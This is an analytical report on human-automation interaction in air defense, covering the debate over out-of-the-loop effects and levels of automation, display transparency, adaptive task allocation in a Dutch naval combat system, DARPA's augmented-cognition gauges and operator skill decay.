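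In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. Wickens and colleagues conceded that the effect's relevance to complex, real work remains an open question. This concession is significant because people use the claim to design safety-critical systems.

### A tendency or a law?

Endsley's broader reply was that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic. More automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, but their likelihood also depends on other tasks, displays and training. If so, one study that doesn't find the effect proves little. Jamieson and Skraaning instead treat the effect as a universal prediction, so they count failures to find it in realistic work heavily against it.

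Endsley's reading is more plausible, but it makes the effect less useful on its own, because a designer also needs to know when automation will make failures worse. One likely factor is whether operators have competing tasks. Endsley argues that automation can free people to take in more information, but that they lose this advantage when another task takes up the freed attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who took up other tasks had lower awareness with automation than when driving manually. Jamieson and Skraaning insist that their crews were also handling several problems at once, so competing tasks may not explain the whole disagreement.

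Endsley also reviewed 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected, and classed 58 percent as involving lost awareness or being out of the loop. This is good evidence that professionals have these problems outside the laboratory. But the list leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident and doesn't compare degrees of automation, so it can't show that more automation would have made the same failures worse.

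### Are levels any use to a designer?

The argument about levels started before the nuclear study appeared, with a critical article by Kaber, who had helped create one of the best-known scales. He admitted that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results and called for more finely divided models. But he still thought the existing models were "handy" and that designers shouldn't give them up without a replacement.

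Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a tool that predicts badly isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it. They saw little point in adding detail if the basic idea was wrong. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens defended his version of the idea and argued that simplifying some parts and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

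The critics' best practical evidence comes from aviation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA working group's finding that several airlines had given pilots a fixed scale of automation levels, then dropped it after using it. Pilots turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer in different combinations, which don't fit on a single scale. The airlines instead let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes, but silence from one audience is weak evidence.

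Jamieson and Skraaning had also run into the problem in their own laboratory. The 2018 slides describe an attempt to check how experts had classified six simulated nuclear scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning counted how often automatic devices acted, how long they acted, and how much manual work replaced them. Different formulas gave different rankings, and almost any classification was possible. For example, if automation acts 50 times for one second each in one scenario and once for ten minutes in another, the first has more automation by number of actions but the second has more by duration.

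This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to assign a single level of automation to a whole plant. It matters less for a narrow choice, such as whether Patriot should wait for permission before firing. Those two modes differ clearly, and a designer can compare how crews perform in each without placing them on a universal scale. But the designer can't assume that the higher mode must produce a certain loss of awareness because of its position on that scale.

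Levels of automation also don't cover some questions that designers have to answer. When planning highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or a single one that coordinates the rest, and whether one person or the whole crew should communicate with it. A missile battery has a similar problem when the battalion station and the battery can both affect an engagement. The tactical director who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed to know what mode the batteries were in, regardless of the level assigned to that mode.

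### Can showing the reasoning replace doing the work?

If operators lose knowledge when automation takes over their work, designers can try to give them back the knowledge instead of the work. Researchers call this transparency, meaning that people can see what the automation is doing, why, and how sure it is. Wickens, its strongest advocate in this dispute, calls it one of the field's great success stories. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have also studied it, have warned against too much enthusiasm.

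Wickens describes a review of 15 studies of transparency. Transparency reduced the harm from automation failures in 12 of them, sometimes eliminating it, and didn't increase the harm in any. Lowering the degree of automation gives up some of its routine benefit, but transparency might not, so Wickens asks whether transparency has any drawback. The count is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large the improvements were, and researchers may have been less likely to publish studies in which transparency had no effect.

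The studies cover several remedies. Some displays show the automation's state in a form people can grasp quickly, and others give its confidence level, explain a recommendation or show the raw data behind it. Training can teach people how the automation works and when it is likely to fail. A driver who knows that the car's sensor can't detect low-contrast objects in fog may watch the road more carefully in fog, even if the dashboard shows nothing new.

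In the Tornado case, a transparent display could have shown the operator that the track had only matched a broad list of criteria and that the battery had never sent the ordinary IFF query. The operator would then have had a reason to treat the missing reply as weak evidence. A display that said only "70 percent confident" would have helped less, because it wouldn't have shown the operator what to check.

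Transparency works best when the operator knows something the automation doesn't. In many experiments with uncrewed vehicles, the computer works as designed but gives bad advice because the commander's intentions have changed, or because of fog or a roadblock. A participant who can see the computer's reasons can spot the outdated assumption.

Transparency helps much less when the explanation uses the same bad data as the decision. In the second 2003 shootdown, interference produced a false missile track. A display that accurately explained the classification might have listed a missile's speed, height and direction, and made the crew more confident. To catch the error, they would have needed a sign of interference or a second radar that showed nothing there.

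Explanations also take time to read. If each takes four seconds, an operator with twelve tracks spends 48 seconds reading before he has checked anything. Wickens recommends keeping such displays simple so that they don't add work or distraction. Showing full explanations only for doubtful tracks would save time, but the computer would again have to identify those tracks.

Clear displays may not fully replace making the decisions oneself. Onnasch and her coauthors checked whether clearer displays had softened the trade-off in their 18 experiments and found no sign of it, but they had too few studies to rule it out. If people remember decisions better when they make them, as Onnasch and her coauthors believe, a good explanation may help an operator understand what is happening now but prepare him less well for what comes next than making the decisions himself would. Bainbridge had the same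 worry about displays that require no thought. Clearer displays also give the operator no practice at running the engagement by hand.

An experiment could separate the effect of choosing targets from the effect of seeing the computer's reasons by giving four groups the same tracks. Two groups would choose which tracks to engage and two would watch the computer choose, with one group of each kind seeing the computer's reasons. In some trials the computer would mislabel a friendly aircraft, and in others it would shut down without warning. If the watchers who saw the reasons caught the mislabeled aircraft as often as the choosers but took longer to recover from the shutdown, a display of the reasons could substitute for choosing when the computer mislabels an aircraft but not when it shuts down.

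## Can automation hand tasks back at the right time?

Automation can sometimes hand tasks back at the right time. A clear display gives an operator no practice at doing the work himself, so some researchers have tried returning the work to him part of the time. In one laboratory experiment, ten minutes of manual control improved later monitoring. Dutch naval officers also worked more efficiently when a computer took over some of their tracks in busy periods. Designing a rule that picks the right moment in combat is much harder.

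The NRC, the U.S. nuclear regulator, describes adaptive automation as automation whose degree changes in real time in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. Ideally, the computer does more when the operator has too much to do and less when the operator has too little.

### A rule for changing the level

The designer of an adaptive system has to decide what to measure, what value triggers a change, which tasks move between the operator and the computer, and who can overrule the change. In a hypothetical rule for a radar operator, the computer takes over identifying tracks on civil air routes when more than 20 tracks are on the display. It returns this task to the operator when the total stays below 12 for two minutes. The operator can cancel either change.

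In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski compare adaptive automation to a controller that reduces an aircraft's fuel flow as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. Adaptive automation similarly adjusts the operator's share of the work as the operator's capacity changes. But no instrument directly measures an operator's remaining capacity, whereas engineers can calculate an aircraft's weight from the fuel it has burned.

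A system can reassign tasks in response to events, such as a hostile missile crossing a certain range. Events are easy to define, but the rule makes the same change whether the operator is idle or swamped. A system can instead use the operator's performance, such as how many faults he misses or how slowly he responds. It then reacts only after he has started to struggle, and outside the laboratory there is often no record of the right answers. Experimenters often get around the lack of right answers by adding a second task and scoring that, but this is impractical on a warship.

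A workload model estimates how busy an operator should be from the number and difficulty of his tracks. It can trigger a change before he slows down, but its estimate may be wrong for a particular operator. The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule, which returns manual control to every operator at set times, whether or not they need it. Physiological signals such as heart rate could also serve as triggers, but they have problems too. De Greef and Arciszewski favor combining several triggers because any one of them can mislead on its own.

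In an adaptive system, the computer decides when to change the division of work, while in an adaptable one the operator decides, as a Patriot crew does when it switches modes. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* also describes arrangements in between, where either the human or the computer can suggest a change for the other to approve.

Adaptable control avoids unwelcome surprises, but the operator has to notice that he needs help and find time to ask for it. De Greef and Arciszewski expect an overloaded operator to neglect this extra job. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) thought flexible automation might help with both lost awareness and skill decay, but warned that an operator still has the extra work of programming, engaging and disengaging the aid.

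### Ten minutes of manual control

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a period of manual control would improve people's monitoring afterward. Over three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, participants did tracking and fuel management by hand while monitoring an automated engine-status task. In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave one group the engine task to do by hand for ten minutes, then returned it to the computer. They called this allocation model-based, although in practice the switch happened at a fixed time. In a second group, they gave the task only to people whose monitoring had been poor.

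Both methods improved monitoring. If the manual period fell exactly in the middle, participants monitored the automation for 40 minutes before it and 40 minutes after it. So the experiment tested attention over more than a brief period, but it can't show whether the benefit would last through a 12-hour watch.

The performance-based rule has the advantage of leaving good monitors alone, but it will often pick the wrong people when there are few faults to score. Suppose the rule returns the task to anyone who catches fewer than 5 of 10 faults. A person who normally catches 60 percent will fall below that threshold by chance about one time in six, while a person who normally catches 40 percent will pass more than a third of the time. Giving everybody ten minutes of manual control may be the better choice when it causes little disruption.

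The performance rule has a worse problem in air defense. The faults that matter there are misclassified tracks, and the system can't count the ones the operator has missed, because if it could recognize them, it could have corrected them. A trainer could insert false tracks to test the operator, but doing so on a live weapon system would require great care.

### How much automation, and for how long?

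Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, varied both the level of automation and the share of time it ran. So did Kaber and Endsley's 2004 article, which probably reports the same experiment. The levels included full automation, supervisory control, two levels with shared decisions, and Batch Processing, in which the person plans and the computer carries out the plan. The automation ran for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 percent of the task, and people worked by hand for the rest.

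Situation awareness and performance on the main task depended more on the level of automation than on the schedule, which had little effect on either. The schedule was the main influence on workload and on how well people watched the gauges, their second task. People's understanding therefore depended more on what they had to do while the automation was on than on how often they worked without it. These results don't contradict the 1996 experiment, which measured how well people monitored automation for failures.

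The level of automation and its schedule also interacted. Batch Processing was the best level overall, and people did best overall when the automation ran all the time, but Batch Processing was not the best level on that schedule. A designer therefore can't assume that the best level from one experiment will work well with the best schedule from another.

Johnson (2025) summarizes the 2004 article more favorably, as evidence that intermediate levels of automation and adaptive automation both improved performance and supported awareness compared with fully manual or fully automatic control. If the article and the dissertation report the same experiment, this summary overstates the benefit of the adaptive schedule.

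The kind of help matters too. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) compared an auditory alert with a driving aid during a visually demanding task. When the help varied with the demands of the task, workload fell for people who got the alert but rose for people who got the driving aid. The task strained their eyes, but the driving aid relieved them of physical actions that took little effort. An air-defense crew struggling to identify tracks would similarly gain little from a computer that took over aiming the launchers.

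### Setting the level for each track

The most detailed attempt to bring adaptive automation to a weapon crew comes from TNO, a Dutch research organization. The Dutch navy's crews were shrinking while the information they handled was growing. TNO's researchers worked on the combat management system, the software that combines a ship's sensor data and helps the command team identify tracks and engage threats.

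Most earlier schemes moved a whole task, such as identification, between human and computer. The Dutch researchers instead divided the work by object, usually a track. The work on each track is to determine what kind of craft it is and whose it is, judge whether it is a threat, watch its behavior and, if necessary, engage it. An officer could identify five odd tracks near the ship himself and leave thirty airliners and merchant ships to the computer.

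The computer assesses every track all the time, even those the officer is handling, and the system stores the two assessments separately. If the officer has labeled an aircraft neutral and the computer now calculates that it is suspect, the system can point out the difference. The level of automation depends on what the computer may do with its own assessment:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
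| ADVICE | Shows its assessment if the officer asks for it |
| CONSENT | Alerts the officer when its assessment differs from his |
| VETO | Acts on its assessment and tells the officer, who can intervene |
| SYSTEM | Takes over the task completely |

The name CONSENT is a little misleading, because at this level the automation mainly checks the officer's work instead of waiting for his approval. VETO is close to Patriot's automatic mode, except that it can apply to one task on one track.

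Before the system starts adapting, users set upper and lower limits on how much it can automate. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, call these limits working agreements and intend them to stop the computer from taking over responsibilities nobody meant to give it. For example, a captain might let the system identify airliners by itself but never let it go beyond CONSENT for engaging an aircraft. The system adapts within these limits, but users have already made the most important decision by setting them.

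### When the computer steps in

The system has separate triggers for an officer who has missed one urgent track and for one who has too much to do overall. De Greef and Arciszewski call the responses local and global aiding, respectively.

Local aiding works as a safety net. It can start when a track reaches a critical range unidentified, or when a hostile missile comes within a certain distance and nobody has engaged it. Suppose a missile flies at 300 meters per second, the ship's weapon can't be used inside 3 kilometers, and an engagement takes 20 seconds. The missile covers 6 kilometers in that time, so the computer has to step in by the time the missile is 9 kilometers away.

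Global aiding needs an estimate of overload. The first candidate measure in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) was the time an officer took to acknowledge the system's signals. In recordings from a trial with eight Dutch warfare officers, one officer averaged 32.9 seconds over three scenarios, with a standard error of 3 seconds. The threshold was the sum of the two, so any response slower than 35.9 seconds would trigger more help.

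In one 21-signal scenario, the officer exceeded the threshold seven times, but that scenario was one of the three used to set the threshold, so this wasn't an independent test. The standard error was also a poor choice of margin, because it measures how uncertain the average is rather than how much single responses vary. With four times as many recorded responses, the margin would shrink to about 1.5 seconds, and the officer would trigger help more often even if he were no slower.

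Signals also arrived unevenly. The officer had none for more than seven minutes at one point, and eight in about 70 seconds near the end. A trigger based on response times can't detect anything during a long gap and may react too late during a rush.

De Greef and Arciszewski therefore added a model of the workload the situation imposes. It counts the tracks, gives extra weight to those that are unknown, suspect or hostile, and allows for the effort of switching between tracks and tasks. The system could also project each track's course to estimate how many will enter an officer's sector in the next few minutes, and so offer help before the officer falls behind.

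The Dutch rule gives a slow officer less to do, whereas the 1996 experiment gave a poor monitor more. Either response can be right, because the officer may be overloaded and the monitor complacent, but a missed signal looks the same in both cases. The number of tracks helps distinguish them, since someone who responds slowly with only five tracks probably isn't overloaded by them. But complacency also appears when people are busy with other tasks, so a high count doesn't prove overload.

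### Eight officers at a simulated console

TNO first checked the workload model with 18 students, who identified tracks on a simplified naval console and defended their ship. The three scenarios had 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 respectively behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. Because the total number of tracks and the number of hostile ones rose together, the experiment doesn't show how much weight the model should give each.

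The main evaluation used four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience. Each spent a day learning to use a four-screen workstation and then ran 20-minute scenarios. Some scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, and others involved smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. The officers had to defend and steer the ship, identify everything around it, and direct a helicopter.

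Performance was clearly better with the adaptive system than without it, and the officers reported no difference in workload or trust. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a 2010 article that appears to report the same trial, puts the gain in efficiency at 60 percent overall and 65 percent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, presumably the smuggling ones. The researchers found no negative side effects.

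The gains were large and came from experienced officers doing realistic work, so this study is better evidence for air defense than the box game. But eight people are too few to rule out uncommon side effects. Efficiency also doesn't show how well the officers understood the tracks the computer was handling, or whether they could have taken them back after a failure.

It is also hard to tell whether the timing of the help mattered. The computer did some of the officers' work in the adaptive runs, so we would expect them to get more done together whenever the help came. A better comparison would include a group given the same amount of help at fixed or random times. If that group did just as well, the elaborate trigger would be unnecessary.

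In the runs without adaptation, officers had more ambiguous tracks in the smuggling scenarios than in the conventional ones, responded more slowly and left more signals waiting. Surprisingly, they rated their workload no higher. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that the officers had kept the work comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something farther away. One officer admitted that he should have given the highest workload rating for much of the time, because he hadn't finished everything.

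This is a serious objection to leaving the switch entirely to the operator, because someone who has quietly reduced his own task doesn't feel overloaded and won't ask for help. But the performance trigger can also be wrong. Warfare officers left more signals waiting than their assistants did, probably because they had been trained to concentrate on difficult cases and leave the easy ones to an assistant, who was absent in these runs. A rule that treated every waiting signal as overload would wrongly classify this sensible prioritizing as overload.

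### Handing over at the busiest moment

Adaptive automation gives the computer the most authority when the operator is busiest. This makes sense for identifying airliners, but it is risky for engagements. If the level changes from CONSENT to VETO because an officer is falling behind, the computer can engage without his approval unless he stops it. He is unlikely to have time to do that, and his silence is more likely than at other times to mean that he hasn't looked.

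Local aiding has a similar problem with deliberate delay. De Greef and Arciszewski would also use it when an operator is postponing a decision with serious consequences. An officer who suspects that a "missile" is really a damaged friendly jet has good reason to wait, but the computer can't distinguish him from one who never noticed the track. He would need a way to mark the track as a deliberate hold, and that mark would have to override the safety net even if the track crossed the critical range.

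The computer may also fail during the peak. If it is handling 20 of 34 tracks when it stops, the officer gets all 20 back at once. At 15 seconds each, he needs five minutes just to look at them, and he still has his own 14. A fixed division of work might have left him slower all evening but more familiar with what was on the screen. Global aiding is supposed to take the work he can give up with the least harm to his awareness, which would reduce the problem if the system can identify that work.

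### Switching back and forth

A badly designed rule can undo its own changes. Suppose the computer takes eight tracks whenever an operator has more than 20, and returns them when he has fewer than 18. With 24 tracks, he loses eight and is left with 16. That is below 18, so the computer returns the eight, and he is back to 24. This cycle could repeat until the raid ends.

Counting all the tracks, including those the computer is handling, stops this cycle. A wide gap between the two thresholds and a minimum time between changes prevent smaller-scale switching back and forth when the total hovers around one value. But a long minimum time also leaves the computer in control after a raid, when friendly aircraft may be returning home.

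In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu studied stabilization as a design choice alongside the trigger and the strategy, and compared moving a whole function with moving part of it. Smaller transfers should cause less abrupt swings. In *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, Giele, Mioch and colleagues include the overhead of coordinating a switch in the model that decides whether to make one. If handing work over and taking it back each take an operator 20 seconds, and the help saves 10 seconds a minute, the change has to last more than four minutes to be worth making, which is longer than many missile raids would last.

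### Whose track is it?

A Patriot crew needs to remember only one mode for each broad type of target, yet in 2003 a tactical director apparently lost track of it. Under the Dutch scheme, each of 34 tracks could have a different level of automation for each of several tasks, and the computer could change those levels without an order. If the computer returns a track to an officer for identification and he thinks the computer is still working on it, he may ignore the track, leaving nobody to identify it.

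The scheme partly protects against this, because the computer keeps assessing tracks assigned to officers and can warn them when its assessment differs from theirs. Working agreements also reduce what officers have to remember, as long as the rules are simple. In a crisis, an officer can easily remember that the computer never engages an aircraft by itself, but not a different limit for every combination of range, speed and identity.

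TNO's researchers still treat mode confusion as an unsolved problem. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) propose different levels of automation for different stages of the decisions of someone supervising several uncrewed boats. They list mode confusion and overreliance on automation in the early stages among the drawbacks. They would let users choose the execution modes before a mission and lock critical tasks to "human-approved" execution, so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode mid-mission.

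However, human-approved execution, as they describe it, lets the system act either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out, even if nobody has approved the action. A supervisor who took the label literally could withhold approval while waiting for more information, and the system would still act when the countdown ended. The design is still a concept, which van Tuijn and colleagues have shown to four naval experts, two for each version of the interface.

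### Manual periods in combat

Ten minutes of manual control did little harm in a simulator, but during a missile attack they could lead to the loss of the crew's base. A schedule that returned control at set times would therefore need to be suspended whenever a threat appeared.

Even in quiet periods, manual control may cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose ten minutes of it lead to two extra mistakes, because the person is less reliable alone than with the computer. Afterward, he catches 60 percent of the computer's errors instead of 40 percent. That is one more catch for every five errors, so the computer has to make ten errors before the extra catches offset the two mistakes. In the complacency experiments, where the computer missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes, ten errors would take between 14 and 50 minutes. If a battery's computer misclassifies a friendly aircraft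 once a month, ten errors would take ten months, and the benefit of a ten-minute exercise would have worn off long before then.

These figures are invented and count every mistake equally. Correctly identifying one friendly jet could outweigh many small errors in labeling airliners, which is a good reason to choose low-risk work for the manual periods. The Dutch scheme allows this, because an officer can identify a few distant tracks by hand while the computer checks his answers and handles the rest. Neighboring batteries could also take turns working manually, so that at least one always has its full automation ready if a raid begins.

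## Can a system adapt to the operator's measured mental state?

Experimental systems have adapted to an operator's measured mental state, mostly by detecting overload and giving the operator less to do. But a crew watching an automatic engagement usually has too little to do, and the sensors that detect overload are poor at showing whether the crew understands what it is watching.

Researchers call this approach augmented cognition. It relies on signals from the operator's body rather than the track counts and response times that the Dutch naval system used.

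### From sensor to action

Sensors first record the signals. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and a near-infrared sensor on the forehead measures blood oxygen, which changes with activity in the brain tissue beneath. Other sensors time the heartbeat, film the pupils or measure how well the skin conducts electricity.

Software then reduces each signal to a few numbers called features. One common feature is the strength of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave that usually weakens when someone concentrates on a task. A classifier, a program trained on data from earlier periods of high and low workload, combines the features to estimate the operator's current state. Based on this estimate, the system may delay a message, show it as text instead of speech, remove clutter from a map or take over a task.

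Suppose a classifier calculates 4*P* − *A*, where *P* is the width of the operator's pupil in millimeters and *A* is the strength of his alpha rhythm. When he is idle, his pupil is 3 millimeters wide and his alpha is 10, so he scores 2. When he is busy, the values are 4 and 6, so he scores 10. The designer sets the threshold at 6, and the system holds back routine messages whenever the score is above it.

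The next day, the electrodes sit slightly differently and pick up alpha at half its former strength. The idle operator now scores 7, so the system holds back his messages when he has nothing else to do. (These numbers are invented, and real classifiers use more features.)

### Twenty gauges on a simulated warship

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a large augmented cognition program in the early 2000s. It hoped to increase tenfold the information a person in combat could manage. The program's manager, Dylan Schmorrow, told Avionics (2005) that for the first 18 months, researchers had to prove they could build gauges of mental state at all. A gauge consists of a sensor and the software that interprets its readings.

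*DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)* (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003) tested 20 gauges from 11 research groups on the same task. Eight participants played a warship commander protecting a convoy. They identified aircraft, warned threatening ones that crossed a line, and shot down any that ignored the warning. Each 75-second wave had 6 to 24 aircraft. The experimenters also varied the share of ambiguous aircraft, and in some scenarios participants had to remember spoken reports about the ship's systems.

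Eleven gauges responded significantly to at least one of these three changes, and eight responded to the number of aircraft. With 20 gauges and three kinds of change, about three significant results would appear by chance. The experiment produced 13, so most of them are probably real.

St. John, Kobus and colleagues, in *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, also report how consistent each gauge was. They counted the participants whose readings had an average correlation above 0.3 with the number of aircraft. These are the eight gauges that tracked that number:

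| What the gauge measured | People in the analysis | Share with a correlation above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse clicks | 8 | 100% |
| Pressure on the mouse | 8 | 100% |
| EEG, "executive load" | 6 | 100% |
| EEG response to communications | 4 | 100% |
| Blood oxygen, left forehead | 8 | 75% |
| EEG, probability of low vigilance | 8 | 75% |
| Blood oxygen, right forehead | 8 | 63% |
| EEG, percentage of high vigilance | 8 | 63% |

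This is a low standard, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation. A pupil-based gauge met it in 57 percent of participants. Three arousal gauges, which used heartbeats or skin conductance, met it in 0, 0 and 17 percent. St. John and colleagues suggest that the game may not have been stressful enough to test the arousal gauges, because mistakes had no serious consequences.

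The two mouse gauges did very well, but the click gauge was almost bound to, because more aircraft require more clicks. It would be almost useless for a Patriot crew in automatic mode, which may not touch the controls for hours. The computer can also count the aircraft on the display without attaching anything to the operator. A brain or pupil gauge is worth the trouble only if it can distinguish an operator who is coping from one who is not when both are looking at the same number of tracks.

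### A gain of 642 percent

In the program's second phase, four industry teams built systems that responded to the operator as he worked. Morrison, Kobus and Brown (2006), in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress*, describe the results:

| Service and job | Team leader | Limit to relieve | Target gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army foot soldier | Honeywell | Attention | 100% | 380% and 100%, on two measures |
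| Marine vehicle driver | DaimlerChrysler | Hearing and vision | 100% | 108% for hearing, 72% for vision |
| Navy missile-strike coordinator | Lockheed Martin | Working memory | 500% | 642% |
| Air Force drone operator | Boeing | Planning and switching between tasks | 100% | 241% |

The Navy demonstrator involved command and control, though not air defense. Its operator managed Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and reassigned them when new targets appeared. The Navy expected one person to take over this work from three. The system estimated the operator's overall load from pupil measurements and used EEG to judge whether that load was mainly verbal or spatial. When the load was high, it delayed routine alerts until he was less busy and presented urgent ones in whichever form, verbal or spatial, he had more capacity to handle.

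Morrison and colleagues give the number of participants as 15 in one place and 12 in another. The participants were Lockheed Martin staff, not expert operators. The improvement was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a percentage gain depends on the starting score. An increase of 13 points is a 650 percent gain from a starting score of 2, but a 130 percent gain from a starting score of 10.

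It is also unclear how much the physiological measurements contributed. The Navy experiment compared the system switched on with the system switched off, so the benefit might have come from putting the alerts in a better order, regardless of the operator's brain activity. Boeing's system offered help when its classifier detected high load and the simulation also showed a backlog of tasks or an urgent new target. The simulation conditions alone might have been enough to decide when to offer help.

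As in the Dutch trial, no group received the same help at times unrelated to their measured mental state. Psychologists have made that comparison with simpler tracking tasks, by switching one person's automation according to another person's schedule. People performed better when the switching followed their own EEG. This is encouraging, but tracking a moving target is very different from deciding which missile should change course.

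In Morrison and colleagues' table for the Marine vehicle, the gain for vision missed its target, and a further test of working memory produced a gain of 103 percent against a target of 500 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with their description of the second phase as "an unqualified success". The setting was realistic, though, with five professional test drivers on public German highways.

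Good timing matters because the help itself can reduce awareness. Honeywell's soldiers became much better at avoiding the enemy when they wore a belt that signaled by touch which way to go. But Morrison and colleagues warn that soldiers who used such aids continuously would lose situation awareness and learn less about their surroundings. Schmorrow likewise told Avionics that a map should stay decluttered only as long as necessary, because the hidden details are valuable for awareness.

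### Does high workload mean lost awareness?

The Navy system's classifier was right about 90 percent of the time, but Morrison and colleagues judged it against the busy and quiet periods that the designers had built into the simulation. The figure therefore measures how well the classifier recognized busy periods, and is only weak evidence that it could detect when the operator had lost track of his missiles.

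An operator can be working hard because he understands the situation well. An officer checking whether a track marked "hostile" is really a friendly jet will probably show high workload. If the system responds by delaying routine messages, it may delay the one about strike aircraft returning to base. Whoever ranked the messages in advance couldn't have known that this one would matter. An operator who has accepted the wrong symbol, however, may be relaxed, and his readings will look normal.

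Designers could train a classifier on awareness, using answers from simulation freezes as examples, but they would have far fewer examples than a known schedule of busy and quiet periods provides. In a 15-minute scenario, the schedule provides a label for each of the 900 seconds, while three freezes provide three sets of answers. Enough of the freezes would also have to occur when the operator had lost awareness of the situation.

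Even a good classifier makes many mistakes if it makes many decisions. Advanced Brain Monitoring, a company that took part in the warship experiment, put the accuracy of its EEG software at about 90 percent when classifying each second. At that rate, it would misclassify about 360 seconds in an hour. If the system instead took a majority vote over every five seconds, and the errors were independent, only about 6 of its 720 decisions would be wrong. But a loose electrode can spoil every reading for minutes at a time, and voting doesn't correct that. Five seconds is also a long time to wait when the battery will launch in 20.

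### Wearing the equipment on watch

Several of the gauges needed individual calibration. Clemson University's heartbeat gauge probably needed at least 15 to 30 minutes of the task to adjust to its wearer. One group using EEG told St. John and colleagues that researchers must record each person's brain activity across the whole range from easy to very demanding work before they can tell whether a reading means overload. A battery would have to calibrate such gauges for every crew member, including replacements who arrived during a deployment.

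Movement and discomfort caused other problems. One participant stopped a session because the equipment hurt. A net with 128 EEG electrodes took under ten minutes to put on, but its wearer had to keep fairly still, and someone had to check the contacts periodically after three hours. A deployed Patriot crew's shift lasts much longer than three hours. The forehead sensor was easier to wear, but the blood oxygen it measures takes 4 to 10 seconds to respond to a change in brain activity.

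Electrical interference was harder to plan for. The group measuring pupils supplied 12 data sets from the warship experiment, then asked for five to be removed because interference had spoiled them. It hadn't seen the problem in its own laboratory or in a pilot study at the same site, and nobody found the cause. Finding the cause would presumably be harder in a control van beside a radar.

Researchers were still optimistic after the DARPA tests. Kruse (2007) wrote in *Operational Neuroscience* that the field was "on the cusp" of moving confidently out of the laboratory. But according to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, an Army project that grew out of the program shifted its focus from developing equipment for operations to recording soldiers during training, so that leaders could compare the sensor data with a videotape afterward.

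These gauges are much easier to use in training. An instructor can discard a bad recording or ask the soldier what he was thinking, and a false reading doesn't change what anyone sees during a fight. Before the equipment could be deployed, Henry Girolamo, who managed the Army's work, wanted experts to decide whether its information was good enough for commanders to change how they communicated with their team leaders.

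### An operator with too little to do

DARPA's program focused on people with too much information. Its systems were supposed to respond to both the upper and the lower limits of a person's capacity, but the teams mostly built ways to relieve overload. A rule that holds back messages when workload is high doesn't help an operator who has watched an empty sky for five hours, because his workload is already low and there may be no messages to release.

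Low readings are also ambiguous. An alert operator watching two airliners may produce much the same reading as one whose mind has wandered. Sleepiness may be easier to detect, since Advanced Brain Monitoring reported that its gauge was highly sensitive to arousal in laboratory studies of sleep-deprived people. The warship experiment didn't test this, because it wasn't designed to vary how awake people were.

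Some researchers have tested adaptive systems on tasks closer to a quiet watch. In *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2004) had people look for a green letter K among other symbols for 40 minutes, with one target a minute. That is long enough for a vigilance decrement to appear, though targets are usually less frequent in air defense.

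In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues asked people to catch the failures of an automated system while they managed resources and tracked a target. The experiments compared using EEG to switch the tracking task with letting the operator switch it, and measured situation awareness separately from workload. Designers of weapon systems need this kind of measurement because a system could make the work feel easier while leaving the crew less aware.

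An underloaded operator needs a reason to think about the tracks, so the system could respond to a low EEG reading by asking him a question, such as which aircraft is closest to leaving its corridor. His answer would show something about his awareness that the EEG can't, and looking for the answer might help him catch up.

A mediocre classifier might be good enough for this job. If it wrongly judges that an operator isn't paying attention, he loses a few seconds answering a question on a quiet night. The designer would still have to stop the questions as soon as a possible threat appeared, and limit how often they came so that operators didn't start answering them without thinking.

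## How fast do skills fade when crews seldom engage manually?

Answering questions about tracks may keep an operator alert on a quiet night, but it doesn't give him practice at engaging targets manually. On average, people who stop using a hands-on skill lose half of what they gained in training within about six to thirteen months. Judgment probably fades faster, though the evidence for that is weaker. Many Patriot operators may also have started with less skill than their qualifications indicated.

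Skill decay is the loss of trained knowledge or skill while a person isn't using it. A briefing can restore awareness lost during a shift, but not a skill last practiced a year ago.

### How much people lose, and when

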